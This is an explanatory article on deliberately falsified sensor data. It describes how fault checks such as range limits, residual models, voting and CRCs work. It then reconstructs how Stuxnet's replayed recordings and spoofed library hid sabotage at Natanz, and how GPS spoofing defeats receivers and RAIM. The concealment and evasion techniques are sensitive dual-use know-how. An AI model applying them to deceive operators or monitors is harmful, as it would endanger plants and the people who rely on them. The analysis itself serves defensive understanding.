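# Deliberately falsified sensor data and why defenses against random faults fail against adversaries

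## How control systems check their sensors against accidental faults

Sensor data falsification means deliberately feeding wrong readings to a system that acts on them. It is especially dangerous to control systems, the computers and machinery that run power stations, pipelines, waterworks and factories by measuring a physical process and adjusting it. Engineers have long protected these systems against sensors that fail by accident. Protecting them against people who falsify readings is harder, because a person can study the protections first.

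As the sensing element in a tank's pressure sensor ages, its readings can drift, so that after some months it reports 9.6 bar when the true pressure is 10. Drift is a random fault, meaning an accidental error in a reading that is caused by wear, noise or damage and is unrelated to the checks on that reading. An adversary chooses false readings on purpose and may know which checks they must pass. For example, an adversary could make the same sensor report a normal 10 bar while the pressure climbs to 14. The best-known case of such an attack is Stuxnet, the malware that came to light in 2010 after it was used against Iranian uranium centrifuges.

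### The control loop

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the loop on which these systems run. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the number to a controller, often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment such as pumps in real time. The controller compares the number with a set point, the value that the operators want, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the command, the process changes, and the sensor measures it again. Each loop takes from milliseconds to minutes. Operators follow the process on a display, where they can also change the set points.

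Because of this feedback, an error in the reading soon changes the actual pressure. When the drifting sensor reports 9.6 bar, the controller lets in more gas until the reading returns to 10, by which point the tank holds 10.4. The display shows a normal 10 bar, so an operator with no other way to check the pressure has no reason to step in.

Many plants have a separate safety system that shuts down the process when it becomes dangerous, but that system also depends on sensors. The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* gives the example of a chemical reactor whose safety function responds to high temperature by cutting off the reactants and opening a vent. An intruder who suppresses the temperature signal disables this function without touching the reactant valve or the vent.

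### The checks and the accidents behind them

A plausibility check tests whether a reading is believable, based on its range, its rate of change or its agreement with other readings. Isermann's *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* describes limit and trend checks on single measurements as the classical approach, to which engineers later added comparison with a model of the process. Some of the clearest published checks come from oceanography, where the US Integrated Ocean Observing System (IOOS, 2020) gives its tests for temperature and salinity sensors as formulas with example limits. Industrial checks follow the same logic.

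Range limits catch broken wires, short circuits and dead sensors. Many industrial sensors transmit their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, so a cut wire, which carries no current, cannot be mistaken for a low reading. Under NE 43, a recommendation of the process-industry association NAMUR, a current below 3.6 or above 21 milliamperes signals a sensor fault. NE 43 does not address cyber security, according to Control Global's *No standard adequately addresses instrument failure modes for security and safety* (2017). IOOS uses two sets of limits. A value that the hardware cannot produce fails, while a value outside a narrower span, which the operator picks from local knowledge and may adjust by season, is only marked as suspect. Range limits do not catch bad values inside the feasible range, as *A Flexible System for Automatic Quality Control of Oceanographic Data* (2015)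 notes.

Rate-of-change limits catch some of the faults that range checks miss. A loose contact or a burst of electrical interference can make a reading jump from 10 bar to 13 and back within a second. Both values may be within the allowed range, but the pressure in a large tank cannot change that fast. In one IOOS example, the difference between two successive temperatures must stay below three standard deviations of the readings from the previous 25 hours, a period long enough to cover the daily and tidal cycles. A related spike test compares a reading with the average of the readings just before and after it. This works for a single bad value, but when a spike lasts for several readings, the test is likely to catch only the jump at its start.

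Frozen-value detection looks for a sensor or data logger that has hung and keeps repeating its last number. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant sensors in smart homes, defines this "stuck-at" fault and notes that the frozen value can lie inside the normal range, where a range limit misses it. The check works because noise means a live sensor almost never returns exactly the same number many times in a row. IOOS marks a temperature reading as suspect when it is within 0.05 °C of the two before it, and fails it when the last five all match that closely.

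Comparison with a model reaches errors that leave each single reading credible. The controller, or a computer beside it, keeps a mathematical model of the process. From the previous state of the tank and the valve commands since then, the model predicts what the sensor ought to report now. The residual is the difference between what the sensor reports and what the model predicts:

residual = reported value − predicted value

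Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, predict sensor readings with a Kalman filter, a standard method that corrects its estimate of the process with each new measurement. When nothing is wrong, the residual (the difference between the measured and predicted readings) averages zero and has a known spread, so a change in either suggests a fault.

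Different faults change the residual in different ways. *Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) reports a test with simulated faults in an instrument that measures mixed flows. A complete failure pushed both the average and the spread of the residual past their limits, while a loss of precision raised only the spread and a sudden bias moved only the average. Slow drift was harder to identify because the average rose so gradually that an observer could mistake it for a natural change in the flow. IOOS warns that automatic real-time checks most likely cannot detect drift at all. Operators often discover that a salinity sensor is fouled only when they replace it. Even the ordinary drift of an ageing pressure sensor is therefore near the limit of what these checks can detect, and the main remedy is to recalibrate on a schedule.

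Voting among duplicate sensors needs no model. If two sensors on the same tank disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. With three, the controller can take the middle value and ignore the outlier. IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, gives comparison between sensors as an example of how designers can ensure that field data are correct. Voting can catch the failure of one sensor as long as the others don't fail in the same way at the same time.

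Checksums protect the message that carries the reading. Noise on a cable can flip a bit and change the reading, so the sender attaches a short check value, which the receiver recalculates and compares. IOOS runs this test near the start of its sequence because there is little point in checking the content of a garbled message.

### How engineers set a threshold

Every check that compares a number with a limit needs someone to choose the limit, and the usual starting point is the false alarm rate: how often the check raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose that the residual of the pressure sensor follows the Gaussian bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ (sigma). An alarm at k standard deviations then goes off by chance with probability

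P(|residual| > kσ) = 2 × (1 − Φ(k)),

where Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k. For k = 3 this is 0.0027, or one reading in 370. That seems rare until one counts the readings. At one a second there are 86,400 in a day, and 86,400 × 0.0027 gives about 233 false alarms.

| Alarm limit | Chance that a normal reading exceeds it | False alarms at one reading a second |
|---|---|---|
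| 3σ | 1 in 370 | 233 a day |
| 4σ | 1 in 15,800 | 5 or 6 a day |
| 5σ | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 20 days |
| 6σ | 1 in 507 million | 1 in 16 years |

No operator can investigate 233 alarms a day from one sensor, and a plant may have a thousand sensors. Even at five sigma, a thousand such sensors produce about 50 false alarms a day. Real noise also tends to produce more extreme values than the bell curve predicts, so the table tends to understate the number of false alarms. Engineers therefore choose wide limits. IOOS describes this compromise for its rate-of-change test, where a threshold set too low causes too many false alarms and one set too high makes the test ineffective.

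Murguia and Ruths combine the residuals from several sensors into one number, z. For a single sensor, z = (residual/σ)², so the five-sigma limit becomes z = 25. For m sensors, z also accounts for correlations between their errors, and in normal operation it follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, whose average is m. The engineer picks an acceptable false alarm rate and uses that distribution to find the matching threshold.

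A wide limit has a price. If σ is 0.05 bar, the five-sigma limit lets through any residual up to 0.25 bar in either direction, for as long as it lasts. Murguia and Ruths set against this single-reading test an older method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small discrepancies:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − b).

The constant b is somewhat larger than the normal average of z, so the total keeps falling back to zero when there is no fault, and an alarm sounds when it passes a threshold. This method detects small, persistent errors much sooner than a fixed limit does. If a fault shifts the residual by a constant one σ and the sensor is read once a second, the five-sigma limit takes almost nine hours on average to raise an alarm. A cumulative sum with b = 1.5 and a threshold of 50 takes under two minutes, with no more frequent false alarms. It still misses errors too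 small to raise the average of z above b, because they add nothing lasting to the total.

### What the checks assume about the fault

An alarm limit chosen to give a certain false alarm rate is based only on how a healthy system behaves. Whether it also catches faults depends on what the faults are like, and the checks assume that faults are rare, mostly independent of one another, and unaffected by how the check works.

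Because accidental faults are rare, engineers can set wide limits and respond slowly, leaving a technician to deal with one bad sensor while the rest of the plant keeps running. Comparing sensors is useful because their faults are usually independent. Voting relies on this, as does a model that predicts one reading from several others, since the prediction is worthless if those others have matching errors. Independence can break down by accident, as when three sensors share a power supply or a faulty calibration. Engineers call this a common-mode failure and reduce the risk by using separate wiring and different makes of sensor.

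The assumption that a faulty reading does not depend on the check is so natural for accidents that it is seldom stated. Suppose the pressure sensor's electronics fail and it reports an arbitrary value between 0 and 16 bar. The five-sigma limit accepts only a half-bar band around the predicted value, about 3% of the scale, so the check catches the failure 97% of the time. That rate depends on the faulty value being equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. It does not apply to an adversary who knows the prediction and the limit, and who can choose a value inside the band every time.

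Adding more checks helps greatly against accidental faults, because an arbitrary error that passes one check will probably fail another. To pass them all, an adversary's false readings must stay in range, change slowly, include some noise and agree with the model. Crude falsification therefore fails, and convincing falsification requires knowledge of the process and access to the signals. But passing every check doesn't guarantee that the readings are harmless.

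Murguia and Ruths treat attacks as induced faults and consider existing fault detection a reasonable starting point. They add that its designers concentrated on faults with a known structure, such as a constant bias or random errors from a particular distribution. Some of the most efficient statistical tests compare the probability of a reading under normal operation with its probability under a fault. Engineers can estimate the probability under a fault from maintenance records when the fault is wear or breakage. An adversary may produce any sequence of readings, so there is no distribution from which to calculate that probability for an attack.

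### Checksums and keyed codes

Error checks on messages between sensor and controller have the same gap. Suppose a sensor sends the reading 1042 along with the sum of its digits, 7. If noise changes the reading to 1542, the digits add up to 12, and the receiver discards the message. But anyone who knows the rule can send 1001 with the sum 2, and the receiver will accept it. Industrial links use a stronger check, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), in which the sender treats the message as a polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and sends the remainder with the message. With a 16-bit remainder, a thoroughly garbled message passes by chance about once in 65,536 times. A forger can pass the check every time by recalculating the remainder, because the rule is public and involves no secret.

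With a message authentication code, the sender computes the check value from the message and a secret key that only the sender and receiver hold. Without the key, nobody can find the right value except by guessing, and one guess at a 128-bit code has a negligible 1 in 2¹²⁸ probability of success. The code also catches line noise, so it does everything the checksum did.

An authentication code protects a message only in transit. A sensor that has been physically tampered with will attach a valid code to a false reading, and an old message can be replayed with its valid code unless it also carries a timestamp or counter. Stouffer and colleagues report that many sensors and actuators, and the protocols that connect them, cannot be authenticated, which makes it possible to replay, modify or spoof the data.

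### Safety standards and security standards

Industry also has separate standards for accidents and attacks. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for functional safety, which means making electronic protective equipment work when needed. Designers who follow it identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and add safety functions until the remaining risk is acceptable. IEC 62443 is a series of standards on securing industrial control systems against intruders. The International Society of Automation issued a new edition of the series' part on organization-wide security (*Update to ISA/IEC 62443 Standards addresses organization-wide cybersecurity*, Gas Processing News, 2025).

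The two families of standards refer to each other. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires designers to consider "malevolent or unauthorised action" when they look for hazards. If such action is reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse the threat, and the standard refers them to IEC 62443 for guidance. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces these clauses and objects that they require analysis and documentation but no specific protective measure. IEC 61511, which covers process plants, goes further. It requires a security risk assessment of the safety system and a design that can withstand the risks identified.

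IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) gives guidance on applying both families of standards together. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) covers malicious actions against the safety controls of machines, but it excludes deliberate changes to wiring and the replacement of components, which are among the most direct ways to falsify sensor data.

Safety analysis also depends on estimates of how often hazardous events occur, which usually come from experience. In the reactor example from the chapter on the two standards, engineers judge the risk of overheating acceptable if experience suggests it will happen no more than once a year. An intruder who overheats the reactor every day can shorten the life of the vessel so much that the original analysis no longer holds.

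## How Stuxnet fed recorded readings to controllers and operators

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where it could gradually wear out centrifuges while the control room screens showed a normal process. A version in circulation by 2007 closed valves so that gas pressure rose inside the centrifuges. Versions from 2009 and 2010 changed the centrifuges' speed. The valve attack is a clear example of a replay attack, in which an adversary records genuine readings and presents them later while the real process does something else. Analysts disagree about whether the speed attack also used recordings.

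### A plant designed to tolerate breakage

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and nuclear weapons use. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, so fast that the heavier molecules gather near the rotor wall. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants connect many in a cascade. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the Natanz layout from the malware and from footage on Iranian television. Each cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and the centrifuges within a stage shared their pipes. Gas entered at stage 10, the largest, with 24 centrifuges. Enriched gas moved from there toward one end of the cascade and depleted gas toward the other.

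The plant's IR-1 centrifuges, based on a European design from around 1970, broke often. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) who put the failure rate at up to ten percent a year. Iran accepted this because it could build centrifuges faster than they broke.

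Its Cascade Protection System made such a fragile plant workable. Every centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast-acting valves on its pipes. If a rotor began to shake, the system closed the three valves to isolate that centrifuge from its neighbours. Staff could then replace the broken centrifuge while the rest kept running. The valves had to close quickly because a crashing rotor releases a pulse of hot gas that can travel down the cascade and destroy other centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013).

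Isolating several centrifuges in one stage raised the pressure, because the same flow of gas had fewer centrifuges to pass through. Iran therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve, with a pressure sensor and a small dedicated pressure controller. When the pressure exceeded a set level, the controller opened the valve and let gas escape into a separate dump system.

Operators saw each running centrifuge as a green dot and each isolated one as a grey dot. An official press photograph from 2008 shows President Ahmadinejad looking at screens with two grey dots. Langner argues that nobody at Natanz would have found this odd. The plant handled frequent accidental failures well, so a few extra would not stand out.

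### The valve attack

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, published by the security company Symantec in 2013, gives the fullest account of the valve attack. Someone submitted this early version of Stuxnet to a malware scanning service in November 2007, but no anti-virus company understood what it was at the time. It spread through project files for the software that engineers use to program Siemens controllers. Before acting, it searched the labels that the plant's engineers had given to their valves and sensors for names and numbers that fitted the Natanz cascades. It then picked six of a possible 18 cascades.

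The attack ran through eight states, which McDonald and colleagues number from 0 to 7.

| State | What the code did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checked the plant's identity and waited for steady operation | about 30 days |
| 1 | Recorded the sensor inputs in 21 snapshots, one second apart | 21 seconds |
| 2 | Began replaying the recording and closed the valves of most centrifuges | start of the attack |
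| 3 | Opened valves at one end of a single cascade to obtain a genuine low pressure reading | not given |
| 4 | Waited for the pressure to rise | up to about 2 hours |
| 5 | Opened most of the auxiliary valves | about 3 minutes |
| 6 | Continued the replay and blocked any attempt to change device settings | about 7 minutes |
| 7 | Reset itself and returned to state 0 | not given |

The long wait in state 0 matters because a short recording is convincing only if the real process would have stayed steady. The code required the auxiliary valves to have stayed still for 300 snapshots and most of the associated pressures to be in their expected range. At least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them for a combined total of more than 297 days. It also checked that between three and seven of the first 21 auxiliary valves had opened in the last two days, presumably a sign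 of ordinary operation.

In state 2, the code isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade. These included every centrifuge in the two stages at either end but none in the feed stage, so gas kept flowing in. Within each of the other stages, the code picked a random centrifuge and closed valves in order from there, so repeated attacks would not always isolate the same centrifuges.

State 4 ended when the pressure near the feed stage exceeded five times its expected value, or when a time limit ran out. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the gas at the rotor wall is normally at 20 to 30 torr, and that uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130 torr at 27 °C. A fivefold increase would raise the wall pressure to between 100 and 150 torr. Uneven solid deposits on a fast-spinning rotor can unbalance and wreck it.

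Analysts disagree about what the auxiliary valves do. McDonald and colleagues think most of them regulate flow into and out of each stage. The Langner Group, Ralph Langner's consulting firm, identified the first fifteen as overpressure relief valves because a control room screen shows the flow through them always leading out of the centrifuges. On that reading, the code kept the relief valves shut while pressure built up, then emptied the cascade through them at the end. The Institute for Science and International Security also thinks most of the valves could lead to the dump system.

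The two analyses also differ on how much damage the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues conclude that the code was waiting for a pressure at which the enrichment system could suffer significant damage. Langner argues that the code's close monitoring of the centrifuges suggests the attackers were trying to avoid a catastrophe. Solidifying gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks the attackers more likely wanted to strain the rotors so that they broke early, though not necessarily during the attack.

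### A working program with false inputs

Stuxnet inserted code for the valve attack between the PLC's program and the signals to and from the equipment. Until the attack began, this code passed all signals through unchanged. During the attack, it fed the program the 21-second recording in a loop and blocked the program's commands to the valves.

The plant's control program kept running during the attack and calculated sensible responses to the readings it received, but those readings had been recorded before the attack. The control room screens took their data from the same controller, so they showed the recording too.

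The exhaust valves were still an obstacle for the attackers. Each stage's pressure controller had its own sensor and could open its exhaust valve independently of the PLC, so false inputs inside the PLC would not have affected it. As the pressure rose, the controller should have vented the gas and ended the attack.

Langner infers that the attackers de-calibrated the pressure sensors. A pressure sensor produces an electrical signal, which the pressure controller converts into a pressure using a stored calibration. Suppose one volt stands for normal pressure and five volts for five times normal. If an intruder overwrites the calibration so that every voltage converts to normal pressure, a controller that receives five volts will calculate a normal pressure and leave the valve closed, even though the sensor and the rule for opening the valve both work correctly.

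Langner says he is uncertain about this step. He assumes a data link between the PLC and the pressure controllers, because the PLC had to influence the exhaust valves somehow, and he infers from the attack code that each cascade had 21 such controllers. If he is right, the attack relied on the ordinary maintenance function that corrects drift. He remarks that the worst vulnerabilities in industrial control systems are features, not bugs, and vendors seldom remove features customers need.

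### The speed attack and the dispute over replay

The later versions of Stuxnet still contained the valve attack but no longer ran it. They targeted the frequency converters, power supplies that set the speed of each centrifuge motor and are controlled by a smaller model of Siemens PLC. According to Symantec's 2011 dossier on Stuxnet, the code first monitored the converters for about 13 days to confirm that they were running normally. It then waited two hours and raised the maximum frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. This frequency corresponds to 84,600 revolutions per minute, about a third more than the normal 63,000. About 27 days later, the code lowered the frequency to 2 hertz, or 120 revolutions per minute, and then raised it again, which took 50 minutes in all.

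Both changes could break a rotor. Albright and colleagues calculate that at 1,410 hertz the rotor wall moves at 443 metres per second, and an IR-1 rotor can withstand at most 440 to 450. The slowdown was dangerous because a rotor vibrates strongly at certain critical speeds below its working speed and may break each time it passes through one. But rotors take time to change speed. Albright and colleagues doubt that the motors reached 1,410 hertz within 15 minutes, and they think the slowdown may have reduced the speed by less than 200 hertz before the run ended.

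According to Langner, Stuxnet recorded sensor inputs and played them back only during the valve attack. He says the most common technical misconception about the malware is that it also replayed normal readings to operators while the centrifuges spun out of control. During the speed attack, the malware suspended the controller's normal program, so there was no running program that needed false inputs. Monitoring software reads speeds from the controller's memory. Since the suspended program no longer updated that memory, any display would have kept showing the last values from before the attack.

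Symantec's dossier instead reports that Stuxnet recorded the earlier operating frequencies and played them back to WinCC, Siemens' monitoring software, during the sabotage. The playback ran on the Windows computer, in a counterfeit copy of the software library that WinCC uses to communicate with the controller.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Langner's argument concerns what happened inside the controller and doesn't rule out a second deception on the Windows computer. McDonald and colleagues list the functions for reading and writing the controller's variables among those that later versions intercepted and version 0.5 did not. This gives Symantec's account some support, but the list doesn't show what the interception was for. Langner also points out that no WinCC screen appears in footage of the Natanz control rooms, so operators there may not have seen the playback.

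Stuxnet used two different attacks. In the valve attack, the controller's program kept running on recorded sensor readings. In the speed attack, that program did not run, and an operator who checked the speeds would have seen normal values, either because the display was out of date or because a recording had replaced the data.

Symantec's dossier was also wrong in 2011 when it described the valve attack as unfinished code that never ran. The Langner Group disputed this at the time, arguing that the few coding errors it had found would not necessarily have prevented the attack. The discovery of version 0.5, which contained the complete code, showed that the attackers had finished it.

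### Why the checks stayed silent

The checks that engineers use against accidental faults failed in the two attacks for different reasons.

A range limit cannot detect the recording, because every value in it is a genuine measurement from a healthy plant. The code ensured this by waiting until most pressures were within their expected range. In the speed attack, the last speed in memory was also normal.

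Rate-of-change limits were also unlikely to detect the replay, because consecutive snapshots came from consecutive seconds of real operation. The only artificial step came when the loop jumped from its last snapshot back to its first. Since the plant had been steady, that step would have been about as small as the ordinary noise between readings.

The search for frozen values comes closest to addressing the problem, but the valve attack would have passed it because the recording included real sensor noise and repeated only after 21 seconds. A display of rotor speeds that had merely stopped updating would have shown no such noise. But a frequency converter holds its motor at a constant speed, so Langner would expect static values on such a display even in normal operation, which makes a frozen-value check of little use for quantities that are meant to stay constant.

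Comparing the readings with a model's predictions would probably have failed as well. Given steady conditions and unchanged valve commands, a model predicts steady pressure, which is what the recording contained. The difference between the predicted and reported pressure would have stayed small while the true pressure multiplied.

The controller's alarm logic was part of the program that received the recording, so the recorded readings did not trigger an alarm. During the speed attack, this logic did not run at all. Symantec reports that Stuxnet also blocked a routine that the controller normally runs at fixed intervals. If the plant used this routine for emergency shutdowns, operators who noticed something wrong could not have shut the drives down safely. The attack also sent commands to switch off the frequency converters' own warnings, according to Albright and colleagues.

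Operators would have checked the pressure display for a lasting difference between the actual pressure and its set point, and the recording contained none. If centrifuges broke later, the protection system isolated them and another dot on the operators' screen turned grey, as had happened since the plant opened. Stuxnet did not try to disable the protection system during the speed attack, so the system would have isolated broken centrifuges and vented excess pressure as usual. This made the sabotage look like the familiar unreliability of the IR-1. Langner estimates that well over half the cost of developing Stuxnet went into hiding the attack.

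Spare equipment would have made no difference. Iran most likely used a version of the large Siemens controller that comes as a redundant pair, so that one can take over if the other fails, and the attack code has routines for handling such pairs. A second controller helps when the first breaks down by accident, but not when both run the attacker's code. Langner argues more generally that safety systems use redundancy and fault tolerance to keep correct code running, but that these features "were never designed to withstand a cyber attack".

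In 2026, the security company SentinelOne discovered an older example of the same weakness in fast16, malware from about 2005 that altered the results of engineering simulations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* reports that it introduced small but systematic errors into the calculations. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) describes a later analysis by Symantec, which found that the code activated only in simulations of explosions where a material's density exceeded 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only when an implosion device compresses it.

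Fast16 also copied itself to other computers on the same network. A scientist who distrusted a result and repeated the calculation on another machine would have got the same wrong answer. Symantec's researchers speculated that a user had noticed an anomaly and gone back to an older version of the software, which Fast16's developers then targeted too. The researchers based this on the order in which the developers added support for different versions. Fast16 falsified calculations rather than sensor readings, but it defeated comparison between machines much as identical false readings defeat comparison between sensors.

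### What could have exposed the attacks

The 21-second recording repeated exactly, which a real sensor's readings would almost never do. Even if noise only flipped the last digit of each reading at random between two values, a sensor would reproduce a given 21-second pattern by chance only once in 2²¹ attempts, or about 2 million. A two-hour attack would have repeated the recording about 350 times. A program that compared each reading with the one 21 seconds earlier would have detected the repetition within a minute or two, but only if someone had thought to look for it. A longer recording would also have been harder to detect.

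The recording also could not respond to commands. If an operator had changed a valve setting during the attack, the displayed pressure would not have reacted. Defenders can exploit this weakness with the hidden test signals described in a later section. A pressure gauge not connected to the controllers would have shown the true pressure.

The speed attack was easier to notice, most simply by its sound. Langner thinks experienced staff in the cascade hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. Stuxnet could also synchronize the attack across several cascades, which would have made the change more obvious. Even if the rotors slowed by only 200 hertz from 1,064, a hum that follows the rotor speed would drop by more than three semitones.

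Stuxnet also left traces on the control network, where an infected WinCC computer regularly queried the controllers for data blocks that no legitimate program used. Langner gives the interval as five seconds, while Symantec describes a check every five minutes. Langner's team found this traffic impossible to miss when they captured it in their laboratory, and he believes that anyone at Natanz who had examined it thoroughly would have become suspicious within hours.

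Engineers could also have inspected the controller's program from an uninfected computer, where Stuxnet's additions at the beginning of the program were visible. On an infected computer, the counterfeit library intercepted the request to read the program and returned it with the malicious parts removed. Stuxnet thus falsified the evidence of its own presence as well as the readings from the plant.

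Someone had to suspect the readings before any of these clues could help. A staff member of Iran's computer emergency response team later told Langner that the team had done no testing of its own in 2010 and had followed his group's published findings.

### What happened to the centrifuges

In the best-known damage estimate, Albright and colleagues wrote in December 2010 that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They relied on the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports. In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed. By the February 2010 report, Iran had disconnected the 1,804 centrifuges in 11 of one module's 18 cascades, though not all of them were necessarily broken. At a failure rate of ten percent a year, a plant of that size would lose about 220 centrifuges in three months, so ordinary breakage would explain far fewer than 1,000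 replacements.

Several details point to Stuxnet. The code returns the motors to 1,064 hertz, which a government official told the researchers in 2008 was the nominal frequency of the IR-1. The highest frequency it sets, 1,410 hertz, is close to the speed at which an IR-1 rotor breaks. The timing also fits. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization said in November 2010 that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", although he claimed Iran had stopped it before it did any harm. President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

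The case remains circumstantial. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used either of the two makes of frequency converter that Stuxnet looked for. A batch of badly made or assembled centrifuges could also have failed together, although it would be odd for the plant's second module to be worse than its first and to take so long to fail. Output is also inconclusive, because production of enriched uranium rose during the same months but stayed far below the centrifuges' design capacity. Langner adds that no outsider knows how many controllers were infected, and that the problems in the 2009 inspection reports could have had a different cause. He estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back by two years.

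Even less is certain about the valve attack. The Institute for Science and International Security calculates that it could have destroyed up to 30 centrifuges per cascade, about 18 percent, if those in the feed stage survived, and up to 54 if they did not. During the plant's first phase of operation, up to 20 percent of its centrifuges crashed, far more than Iran had expected. Average output per centrifuge also fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009, when the early version was still active. The institute treats these figures as preliminary because incompetent operation could have caused the same failure rate.

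## How a false GPS signal takes over a receiver: the drone and yacht tests

The attackers had to get Stuxnet inside a guarded plant before they could falsify any readings. A satellite navigation receiver is easier to reach, because its input arrives by radio and anyone close enough can transmit on the same frequency. Spoofing sends a counterfeit signal that the receiver treats as genuine, so it reports a false position or time with no sign of trouble. Jamming only blocks the real signal, and the receiver detects the loss. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used spoofing to make a small unmanned helicopter dive in 2012 and to steer a 65-metre yacht off course in 2013.

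### How a receiver works out its position

GPS is the American global navigation satellite system (GNSS), and Galileo is the European one. Each satellite broadcasts the time from an atomic clock and data about its orbit. The receiver subtracts the time the signal was sent from the time it arrived, then multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so the delay is roughly 0.07 seconds.

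Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, and an ordinary receiver's clock is not nearly accurate enough for this calculation. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite i it has one equation:

measured distance = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c × b

Here (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. Because there are four unknowns, the receiver needs four satellites, and solving for b gives it the exact time along with its position. Mobile phone towers, power grid monitors and automated trading systems use GPS mainly for the time.

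Anyone who controls the signal delays can choose the position and time that the receiver calculates. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that military GPS signals are designed to be unpredictable, but civil signals have no encryption or authentication, their format is public, and even the data they carry are highly predictable. A civil receiver, like a controller that relies on a checksum, can therefore reject a garbled signal but not a well-made forgery. A later section discusses the digital signatures that satellite operators can add.

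Encryption alone does not prevent a replay attack, because an attacker can record the satellite signals and rebroadcast them more strongly without being able to decode them. According to Psiaki and Humphreys in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, in the simplest case the victim's receiver calculates the position of the attacker's receiving antenna and a time slightly in the past. The copies always arrive later than the originals, so a receiver with a good clock of its own may notice the jump in time.

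### A gradual takeover

A receiver tracks each satellite by keeping an internal copy of the expected signal aligned with the incoming one. An attacker could jam the receiver until it loses the signal, then transmit a stronger counterfeit when it searches again, but the interruption might reveal the attack.

Psiaki and Humphreys describe a way to avoid the interruption. At first the counterfeit matches the true signal but is too faint to affect the receiver. The attacker raises its power until it is stronger than the true signal, and the receiver's internal copy starts to follow it. The calculated position is still correct because both signals have the same delay. The attacker then changes the delays gradually, for all the satellites together, so that the calculated position moves away from the true one. The receiver never loses its lock on any satellite.

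The attacker has to receive the real signals and know where the victim is, or the counterfeit will not match at the start. For a short period, the two signals also overlap imperfectly and distort each other. A receiver can look for this distortion, but genuine signals that bounce off nearby surfaces cause similar distortion, so a detector must tolerate some of it to avoid false alarms. The distortion also disappears once the two signals have moved apart.

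The false movement also has to be believable. *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth*, by Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues, describes a deliberately absurd test from 2014, when the Texas team returned to the same yacht to help test a spoofing detector. Over 50 minutes, the forged signals moved the yacht's apparent position from the Adriatic to the coast of Libya in a straight line through the Earth, at more than 900 knots and up to 23 kilometres below the surface. The ship's receiver displayed these readings, but a crew would have dismissed them at once because the yacht could manage only about 15 knots. Simple limits on speed and position would catch this forgery, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden must shift the false position slowly.

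### Why RAIM misses a consistent forgery

Receivers in aircraft and other safety-critical systems often have a consistency check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). *Detection and Exclusion RAIM Algorithm against Spoofing/Replaying Attacks* (Zhang, Tuhin and Papadimitratos, 2015) notes that RAIM's designers did not have malicious faults in mind.

RAIM needs more satellites than the position calculation does. With only four, the receiver can find a position and a clock error that fit all the measurements exactly, even if one of them is wrong. With a fifth, the receiver can check for errors by finding the position that best fits all five distances, then calculating how far each measured distance is from that fit, which is called its residual. If one satellite's clock has failed, its distance will not fit and the residuals grow. With a sixth satellite, the receiver can usually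 tell which one is at fault and ignore it.

To see what this test can and cannot detect, suppose a ship is 60 kilometres along a straight channel, with transmitters at the 0, 100 and 200 kilometre marks, and all the clocks are perfect. Each measured distance implies a position for the ship.

| Transmitter | No fault | Second clock faulty | All three signals forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0 km | 60 km away, so ship at 60 | 60 km away, so ship at 60 | 61 km away, so ship at 61 |
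| At 100 km | 40 km away, so ship at 60 | 43 km away, so ship at 57 | 39 km away, so ship at 61 |
| At 200 km | 140 km away, so ship at 60 | 140 km away, so ship at 60 | 139 km away, so ship at 61 |

The faulty clock puts the ship at 57 kilometres, but the other two transmitters put it at 60, so the receiver can discard the faulty measurement. The forger picks a false position, 61 kilometres, and calculates its distance to each transmitter. All three measurements then agree with zero residuals, although the position is wrong by a kilometre.

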